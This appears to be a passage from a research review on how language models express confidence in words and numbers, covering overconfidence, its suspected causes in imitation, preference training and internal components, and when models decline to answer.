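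Ordinary answers contain more kinds of hedging than any fixed list can cover. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had five people score the confidence of each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the average score. The model's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly for a score. The test sentences were probably easier than average, because Tao and colleagues discarded scores far from those of their most careful annotators, keeping 12,762 of 50,000 scores. They accept that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

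### What "very likely" means to a model

Surveys of what people mean by phrases such as "possible" could mislead researchers if models use the same phrases differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, what probability each of eleven phrases conveys. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do and gave similar values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. People disagree about this word more than about most others.

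The models generally gave probability words somewhat higher values than people did, including "unlikely" and "improbable". If a model describes a side effect as "unlikely", a patient may therefore infer a lower risk than the number the model would give.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used phrases consistently. They gave the model a percentage, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what percentage the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original percentage by 4.5 points on average. Four smaller models, including Mistral 7B and GPT-5.4 nano, were off by 26 to 28 points, slightly worse than the 25-point average error they would have had by answering 50% every time.

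Duan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but their values for GPT-4o in effect measure how often it is right when it uses a phrase, not what it would say the phrase means. They report that for GPT-4o "very likely" stands for only 36%, compared with 85% among people, and "likely" stands for zero. To get the GPT-4o values, they had it answer science questions using phrases from their list, then searched for the value of each phrase that best predicted which answers were right. With one phrase per answer and plenty of data, the best value is the share of answers containing the phrase that are correct.

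The individual values look unreliable even as estimates of accuracy. The fit for GPT-4o gives "because", "can" and "very likely" the same value, 36%. For GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, "likely" gets 99.7% and "highly likely" gets 0.8%. Some of the phrases may not express confidence. One exam question asks for "the most likely underlying cause", and the procedure counts "most likely" in the reply as a marker of confidence, although the model may only be repeating the question.

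The fitted values can still be useful in combination. On school mathematics problems, the AUROC of GPT-4o's wording was 0.41 with the human values and about 0.60 with the fitted ones. The fitted values don't show that "very likely" means "uncertain" in GPT-4o's answers.

### Wording compared with accuracy

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) did early work on this problem in *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*. They sorted a dialogue agent's replies into "don't know", uncertain and confident, and used fine-tuning to control which kind the agent produced. Tao and colleagues consider the three categories too coarse for the variety of hedges in ordinary language.

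In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto discussed why models may be less accurate when they use phrases that express certainty, the opposite of what a reader would expect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that models rarely express confidence in words unless a prompt asks them to.

Tao and colleagues tested newer models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions hard enough that GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right. They asked each question plainly, then again with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The table shows six of the models.

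| Model | ECE: plain / told to hedge | AUROC: plain / told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 / 0.196 | 0.616 / 0.818 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.297 / 0.193 | 0.510 / 0.697 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.614 / 0.326 | 0.694 / 0.797 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.484 / 0.342 | 0.759 / 0.808 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.578 / 0.431 | 0.497 / 0.573 |
| GPT-5 | 0.471 / 0.467 | 0.504 / 0.528 |

Every model was poorly calibrated when given the plain question, and on such a hard test the error is almost certainly overconfidence. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 most and barely changed GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4's hedged wording was also far better calibrated than its stated percentages, which had an ECE of 0.495. The AUROC figures reflect refusals as well as hedging, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. A model could therefore raise its score by declining the questions it would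 have got wrong.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, by Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, focuses on strong wording. The test had 7,494 academic multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompt contained ten worked examples, half expressing certainty and half expressing uncertainty, so that the models would use such expressions too. Human annotators graded GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on their judgements graded the phrases of two Llama 3.1 models.

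Across the five languages, 15.22% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39.15% for Llama 70B and 49.04% for Llama 8B. These overconfidence rates partly reflect how often the models are wrong in general, so the table compares them with each model's overall error rate, calculated from the baseline accuracy that Rathi and colleagues report.

| Language | GPT-4o: all / strongly worded | Llama 70B: all / strongly worded | Llama 8B: all / strongly worded |
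|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% / 11.3% | 33.3% / 35.6% | 40.6% / 38.0% |
| French | 23.7% / 16.0% | 42.5% / 42.8% | 62.8% / 62.7% |
| German | 22.2% / 15.4% | 65.5% / 66.4% | 77.0% / 76.8% |
| Japanese | 22.9% / 14.9% | 54.1% / 53.1% | 68.7% / 69.6% |

GPT-4o's error rate was about 7 or 8 percentage points lower when it used strong wording. For the Llama models, strong wording made almost no difference to the error rate, so it gave readers little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

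People surveyed read "absolutely certain" as 92% and "certain" as 96%, so a calibrated model would be wrong on 4% to 8% of such answers. By that standard, GPT-4o was moderately overconfident in English, with an error rate of 11%, and the Llama models were severely overconfident. However, the boundary between moderate and strong wording is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about it. The prompt also asked for markers, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models use strong wording by default.

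### Wording compared with internal uncertainty

A model may sound too certain because its internal confidence is too high or because its wording does not reflect that confidence. Researchers call wording faithful when it matches the model's internal uncertainty, which they estimate from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers.

Wording can be faithful to a model's internal confidence and still be overconfident. Suppose a model's token-probability confidence is 92% on each of 100 questions, it writes "almost certain" every time (92% in the survey table), and it gets 60 right. The wording matches the internal confidence exactly, but both exceed accuracy by 32 points, so making the wording more faithful would not reduce the overconfidence.

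Wording can also match accuracy without being faithful to the model's internal confidence. Suppose another model writes "very likely", which people take to mean an 85% chance, on all 100 questions and gets 85 right. When asked repeatedly, it always gives the same answer to 70 of the questions, and it gets all 70 right. On the other 30, its answers split evenly between two options, and it gets 15 right. The phrase is well calibrated over the whole set, but it understates the model's internal confidence on the first group and overstates it on the second. A reader can't tell from the phrase which answers to check, although the repeated answers would show this.

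In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva measured faithfulness by comparing the decisiveness of a model's wording with the agreement among its repeated answers. They found that the two did not match under any prompt they tried. Tao and colleagues contrast this finding with their own results from the hedging instruction, but they compared wording with accuracy instead. Better calibration for Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't show that its hedges became more faithful, so both findings could be right.

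In Duan and colleagues, two replies from DeepSeek-V3.1 express a level of confidence that does not match the consistency of the model's answers. Asked how to bring on a sneeze, the model gave the same correct answer, looking into sunlight, in all five samples. When instructed to express uncertainty, it wrote that it was "not completely confident". On a medical question, its five samples gave three different diagnoses, but under the same instruction it was "fairly confident" in a wrong one. The samples were generated without that instruction, so the change of prompt may explain part of the mismatch.

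The largest recent comparison of models' expressed confidence with internal signals used ratings instead of ordinary wording. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. The models scored their own answers from 0 to 10. The paper calls this score linguistic confidence, and it counts as verbalised confidence in this report. On eight classification tasks, the researchers compared the score with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

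Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between models' stated and internal confidence across individual questions, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.483 when they compared averages for whole tasks, models and prompts. A model may therefore state higher confidence on tasks where its internal confidence is higher, but its stated confidence may still be a poor guide to which answers within a task are doubtful.

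One reason is that many models gave nearly every answer a high score, so the scores varied too little to follow the token probabilities from question to question. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the scores and weakened their relation to the token probabilities. Telling the model to reflect those probabilities did not significantly strengthen the relation.

On Ruin Names, a task about humorous changes to names, the scores followed the token probabilities fairly closely even though accuracy was relatively low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores and probabilities may both have reflected how familiar a name looked. Agreement between two signals from the same model is therefore weak evidence that either reliably indicates whether an answer is correct.

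The word "overconfidence" adds to the confusion. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) uses it for stated confidence that exceeds internal certainty, in an experiment where models choose a position on an agreement scale. The measure is

gap = C − (1 − H)

where C is the stated confidence and H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options, a measure of how spread out they are, scaled to run from 0 to 1. No correct answer enters the formula, so a model could be right every time and still count as overconfident. The scale causes a further problem. Suppose there are five options, and the model assigns 80% to one and 5% to each of the others. H is then about 0.48, so internal certainty is about 0.52. If the model states 80% confidence, exactly the probability of its choice, the formula still reports overconfidence of 28 points.

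Training a model to word its answers more faithfully to its internal confidence can improve its calibration if that confidence is calibrated well enough. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B so that its hedges reflected the agreement among ten sampled answers. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the ECE of its wording fell from 0.440 to 0.284 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On the harder SimpleQA, the ECE fell only from 0.778 to 0.755. Agreement among samples was badly calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.486, so even perfectly faithful wording would have been overconfident.

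### How people respond to confident wording

Overconfident wording does harm only if people act on it. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people for each of French, German and Japanese, all bilingual in that language and English. The participants saw hard geography questions with only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on replies with wording that expressed certainty 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

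High reliance isn't necessarily excessive, since most of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in the other experiment were right. Rathi and colleagues therefore multiplied the reliance rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, to estimate how often someone would accept a wrong answer when the wording is strong. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama 8B, it was 25% and 55%. These estimates combine results from two sets of questions. They also assume that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, but people who know something about the subject might accept fewer wrong answers.

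The Japanese results also show that more hedging doesn't necessarily make users more careful. In Japanese, 59% of the markers GPT-4o produced were weak, but participants relied on hedged replies more often than they did in English. They may have treated the hedges as ordinary politeness.

Like strong wording, a long explanation can make users trust an answer more than they should. Petridis and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which users overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

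In both earlier work by Zhou and colleagues and the bilingual experiment, people relied even more on plain statements than on statements with strengtheners. Removing words such as "definitely" would therefore do little to reduce overreliance. Models seldom add markers unless a prompt asks for them, so most of the unwarranted certainty users see probably comes from plain statements, which the overconfidence rate does not count.

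## Why stated confidence runs too high

Researchers have traced inflated confidence percentages to the human writing that models learn from, to later training that rewards confident replies, and to a bias towards answers that appear in the model's own turn of a conversation. Others have looked for the computations inside models that raise these percentages, but so far only in small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

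### Imitation of human writing

Models, like people, usually state their confidence in round numbers. Xiong and colleagues point out that the models' multiples of five resemble patterns earlier researchers found in training text, and they suggest that models imitate the way people express confidence. Opening the prompt with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" barely changed the numbers, as one would expect of a fixed habit.

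*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern in five models on 10,000 reasoning problems. Most confidence values were above 90%, although accuracy differed considerably between models. A habit of writing "95%" could explain this result, but so could several other causes.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) tests imitation more directly by tracing stated confidence back to training examples. The method retrieves two sets of examples, one that shares content with the question and one that contains expressions of confidence. It then uses gradients, which show how each example would adjust the model, to estimate which set influenced the stated number more. The paper concludes that at least some models partly imitate expressions of confidence instead of relying fully on relevant content.

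A training set with few low confidence targets can lead a model to overstate its confidence, as Cacioli (2026) found by accident in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% right. Cacioli fine-tuned it to state confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, but kept only questions whose most common answer was right. Most targets were therefore 95%, and the model kept stating near-maximum confidence. After Cacioli added the 893 questions the filter had removed, the model stated 5% about half the time and 95% the other half, and its AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774. Training on shuffled targets brought no improvement. This was an unplanned follow-up on one small model, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

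Another test is to compare instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this for six open models on MMLU, a set of academic questions with four options each. They asked the models for a separate percentage confidence in each option. The ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in their usual chat format.

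Only one option in four is right, so underconfidence can contribute at most 0.25 to this error. Five of the six base models had errors above 0.25, so they were already overconfident to some degree. But the ECE of their P(True), the probability they assigned to the word "true", averaged 0.10. The base models therefore had a fairly well-calibrated signal that their stated percentages did not reflect. Imitation could explain this mismatch, but not why the error grew after post-training.

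### Reward models and other post-training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pairs of replies. Developers train a reward model to score the preferred reply higher, then adjust the language model to produce replies that score well. If the reward model scores confident replies higher whether or not they are right, the language model will learn to state high confidence.

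Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias by making two copies of existing replies, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a score from 7 to 10. The models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the reply. In a separate comparison on CommonsenseQA, models trained with RLHF gave mostly high confidence scores, while their pre-RLHF versions used more of the scale.

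The training experiments support the explanation less clearly. The table gives the ECE of Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence prompts | Confidence prompts and corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
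| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in this training run it lowered the ECE on four of the six tests, partly because accuracy rose. The prompts did not ask for confidence, so few responses stated a number that could raise their reward. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for it, the ECE was higher than before RLHF on five tests, and the AUROC fell to within 0.03 of chance on all six.

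To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it further with the loss

L = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward for a reply with a high or low confidence score attached, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the reward model prefers high confidence on replies that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. This correction lowered the ECE on every test. However, it adds a new incentive for calibration as well as removing the old bias, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the original overconfidence the bias had caused.

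Models can also become overconfident without a reward model. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, raised confidence without improving performance. This happened even in languages missing from the tuning data.

Post-training does not simply raise every kind of confidence. For *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5 7B on the same mathematics problems and measured confidence from token probabilities. The first version learned from a stronger model's correct solutions, the second made its own attempts with token-by-token guidance from the stronger model, and the third received a reward for each correct final answer. In the third version, confidence before any reasoning had an AUROC of 0.320 for predicting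 success, so it was usually higher on problems the model went on to fail than on those it solved.

The rewarded version's confidence after the reasoning was the most useful. Taking a vote among only its most confident 10% of solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered the accuracy of each other version by at least 5 points. This result doesn't test the reward-model explanation, because the reward depended on correct answers instead of human preferences and nobody asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

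Once a model states high confidence almost every time, further reinforcement learning may not change the habit. This training can only reward values that the model produces, and Wang and colleagues argue that a narrow range leaves few alternatives to reinforce. They therefore first broaden the range with supervised fine-tuning. Still, training can reverse overconfidence in some cases. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence errors without reducing its accuracy.

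### Answers in the model's own turn

Chat models receive conversations in a format that labels each turn as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU, confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) were both higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by the amounts shown in the table.

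| Form of confidence | Six open models: confidence / ECE | GPT-5.2: confidence / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points / +0.098 | +7.6 points / +0.077 |
| Percentage | +18.1 points / +0.179 | +11.2 points / +0.087 |
| Label from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points / +0.261 | +22.2 points / +0.113 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and recommend presenting a model's answer as user input before asking for its confidence. Their headline improvement of "up to 26%" is the 0.261 in the table, which is an average over six models when confidence was stated as labels. When confidence was stated as percentages, the effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options.

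Models were less confident in an answer when it appeared in the user's turn instead of their own, whereas sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have made them more confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it was confident in that answer. But on MMLU the experimenters inserted each of the four options, so the model had not chosen most of the answers it rated. The wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", and either this or the move to the user's turn could have lowered confidence.

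The improvement in calibration may also be only a general reduction in confidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every option when one in four is right. Its ECE is 0.65 and its Brier score is 0.61. If it states 72% instead, its ECE falls by 0.18 and its Brier score by 0.20, although it is no better at identifying the right option. The average improvements for confidence stated as percentages were almost the same, at 0.179 for ECE and 0.195 for the Brier score. Confidence also remained much too high under user framing. Confidence in the four options should total 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the form of confidence, compared with 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn.

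### Components that raise the number

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. These components add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two 3-billion-parameter models for the components that raise stated confidence.

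The models first answered a factual question, then rated that answer from 0 to 99. To follow the rating inside the network, Zhao and colleagues measured the preference for high numbers just before the model wrote one:

preference = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

The researchers took questions the model had got wrong and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. For the search, they kept only the cases where this sharply lowered the preference. They then scored every connection between components by how much its signal differed between the two versions and how strongly the preference responded to that signal.

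The 3,000 highest-scoring connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. When Zhao and colleagues disabled components one at a time, those that mattered were mainly in the middle and later layers.

Finally, they changed the ten highest-scoring components while the model was rating its answer. For each component, they averaged the difference in its output between the wrong and corrected versions, then subtracted part of it on every question in the dataset. The table gives the ECE before and after, at the subtraction strength that worked best on each test.

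| Model | PopQA | NQ-Open | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.281 → 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.507 → 0.088 | 0.171 → 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.647 → 0.068 | 0.626 → 0.109 | not tested |

Mostly the same components mattered across datasets. Of the ten highest-scoring components on PopQA, eight in the Qwen 3B model and seven in the Llama model were also in the top ten on both other tests. When Zhao and colleagues reworded the request for confidence on PopQA, six to eight of the Qwen model's top ten stayed in the top ten. The 7B model partly tested whether the results hold at a larger scale, but it comes from the same family as one of the small models. The gains were also weaker on MMLU, the only multiple-choice test.

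A control experiment, however, showed that these components respond mainly to whether an answer is the one the model gave, and little to whether it is true. On PopQA, replacing the Qwen model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered its preference by 8.5, another wrong answer lowered it by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length lowered it by 8.7. In one example, the model had wrongly called Henry Feilden an architect, and the replacements included "politician" (correct), "priest" (wrong) and "board game" (unrelated).

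A lower ECE does not necessarily mean that the remaining confidence is more informative. Replacing the outputs of Llama's components with fixed averages gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161 on PopQA. Subtracting half the average difference gave a worse ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146, so it must have kept more of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that Platt scaling, a simple formula fitted to graded answers, reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network, so the value of their intervention is as evidence about the causes of overconfidence.

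### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model's stated confidence may be wrong because its activations contain information about whether it is likely to be right, but that information doesn't affect the percentage it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, call this a readout failure. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Each probe finds a direction in activation space along which the quantity it predicts increases.

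Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, like north and east on a map. Walking east doesn't take anyone further north. For directions a and b, the usual measure is the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal directions and −1 for opposite ones. Miao and Ungar found a value below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5 7B. A change along the direction for stated confidence therefore barely moves the activations along the direction for accuracy.

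That alone is weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar therefore compared a set of ten directions for confidence with a set of ten for accuracy. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The strongest correlation between the two sets reached 0.40 in one layer, so stated confidence may still follow accuracy to some extent.

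Asking the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply seemed to make the two directions oppose each other. Their similarity, measured from contrasts between high and low cases, was as high as +0.26 when the model only gave a rating and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the difference came from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from completed reasoning.

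Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then pushed the activations along the confidence direction until the stated confidence matched the target. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. This shows that the activations held enough information for much better calibrated confidence.

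Models differ in how much of that information their stated confidence leaves out. On trivia, Cacioli's untrained Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence and 0.805 for a probe on its last layer. In the forecasting model of *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the stated probabilities and the probe had AUROCs within 0.002 of each other, but the ECE was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. The model ranked its forecasts as well as the probe did, but its higher probabilities were too high. Forecasts at 93% came true only 70% of the time.

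### Whether the explanations compete

Most of these explanations can be true together. Imitation could give a base model a tendency to state high round numbers, preference training could strengthen it, and the components that Zhao and colleagues found could produce those numbers in the finished model. Consistent with this, Miao and Ungar raised and lowered the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models using directions taken from their base versions, so post-training had apparently not replaced the mechanism. Looking for the components before and after each stage of training, as Zhao and colleagues propose, would be a stronger test.

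The evidence on how ownership of an answer affects confidence is harder to reconcile. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that simply placing an answer in the model's turn raised confidence in it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, confidence fell sharply when a substitute replaced the model's own answer, even though the substitute was also in the model's turn. Position can't explain that fall, but the size of the fall isn't typical, because the paper's search used only questions on which substituting the correct answer lowered confidence. An experiment could separate the effects of position and authorship by placing the model's own answer and a substitute in both the user's and the model's turns, with the same wording throughout.

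Models' failure to report their internal uncertainty can't be the whole explanation either. In hedging experiments by Tao and colleagues, even agreement among a model's sampled answers was badly calibrated on hard factual questions. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may contain no usable sign of its error.

These findings do not by themselves explain why a model answers instead of declining. Leng and colleagues compared identical replies with different confidence scores attached, so they did not test whether reward models prefer a wrong answer to "I don't know". Zhao and colleagues intervened only after the model had answered, so their changes could lower the confidence rating of a wrong answer from 90% to 20% but could not remove the answer. The decision to answer may have other causes, such as grading that rewards guessing.

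## When and how often models decline to answer

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, define it as the refusal to answer a query. They describe three grounds for refusing. The query may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know. The model may not know enough to answer reliably. Or the answer may conflict with human values, for example by endangering someone's safety or privacy. The survey combines these grounds in a refusal function r, which runs from 0 for a full answer to 1 for full abstention:

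r = 1 if any of a, c and h is 0

r = 0 if a, c and h are all 1

r = M(a, c, h) in every other case

Here a is the degree to which the query can be answered, c is the model's confidence in its response, h is how well the query and response fit human values, and M is a rule the system's designer chooses, such as a weighted average. If a, c or h is zero, the model abstains fully, so it declines a question that has no answer even when its confidence is high.

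Values of r between 0 and 1 represent partial abstention, as when a reply begins with "I can't answer" and then offers a guess. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty, so by their definition "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure" is a form of abstention even though it gives an answer.

A reported abstention rate depends on where researchers draw the line on this spectrum. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a text-matching rule alongside its language-model graders. The rule counts a reply as an abstention if the first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure", so it would count the Canberra reply. The study also codes a reasoning model's reply as an abstention if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning, although running out of tokens has little to do with doubt.

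### Unanswerable questions and gaps in a model's knowledge

Some questions can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions have no agreed answer, however much detail the user adds. Still others, such as the birthday of an obscure person, have an answer that a particular model may or may not have learned.

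Every model should either decline to name a dose for the dog or ask for its weight. Experimenters can therefore label such questions in advance and count how often a model declines them. They can't label the birthday question this way, because the right choice depends on how likely the model is to be right and how bad a wrong answer would be. A model that is 95% likely to know the date should usually give it, but one that would be guessing among 365 days usually shouldn't.

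### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining always scores zero, so answering pays only if this is at least zero, which means

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. It is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.67 for the penalty of 2 that Ghosh and colleagues used, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10. The table gives the expected score for answering at several values of p.

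| Chance of being right | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.60 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.40 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.20 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.45 |

The option to reject a case instead of classifying it is much older than language models. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* for the classic approach of penalising errors, and note that rewarding abstention has the same effect. If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer zero and an abstention t, answering gives the higher expected score when the probability of being correct is above t. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" therefore leads to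 the same decisions as deducting three points for an error and giving zero for abstaining.

A model can act only on its own estimate of p, so an overconfident model will abstain too rarely even if it follows the rule perfectly. Suppose its estimate is 90% for a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, answering appears to gain 0.6 points per question but actually loses 0.6 on average.

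### How often models decline unanswerable questions

In an early test, *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) gave six models 2,900 multiple-choice questions with five options each. In half of the questions, they replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one. Every question also had an option reading "I Don't Know/None of the above", which was the right choice for the altered half. The questions covered simple facts about people and works (PopQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India.

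The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the six, when the prompt offered the option but didn't encourage the model to use it. The shares of answerable questions that it declined or got wrong are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Questions | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Answerable: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 83.6% | 91.2% | 8.2% | 0.6% |
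| MMLU | 26.0% | 77.0% | 2.4% | 20.6% |
| Carnatic music | 32.8% | 48.0% | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Of the answerable questions it didn't get right, the model declined nearly all on PopQA, where there were few, but only about one in ten on MMLU. A warning about the consequences of wrong answers raised its abstention on the unanswerable MMLU questions from 26.0% to 38.6%, but it got slightly more of the answerable ones wrong (21.8%). The warning apparently helped the model detect missing options but not gaps in its own knowledge.

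These figures are harder to interpret because the option reads "I Don't Know/None of the above". A model will choose it both when it can't answer the question and when it can but the correct answer isn't listed. The high figure on PopQA may therefore reflect GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of the people and works in the questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues built a much broader test of 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others lack essential information or leave it unclear what the user wants. They made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question, so a model might be asked how many apples are left without being told how many there were.

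The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Expressions of uncertainty and caveats counted as abstentions. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Model size made almost no difference, since the Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall. A small Llama model judged which replies were abstentions and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not mean much. The models tested, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also well behind those of 2026.

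Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct answer from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain", which the prompt presented as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. The models are unlikely to have answered because they overestimated their medical knowledge, since no model can know which treatment is right for an unstated complaint. It is more likely that a list of options leads models to pick one, whatever they know. If so, multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how often models decline questions in ordinary conversation.

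*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), another medical study, reports that offering the option to abstain raised most models' measured uncertainty and increased abstention more than removing details from the question or adding misleading options did. It also reports that larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

### The effect of reasoning training

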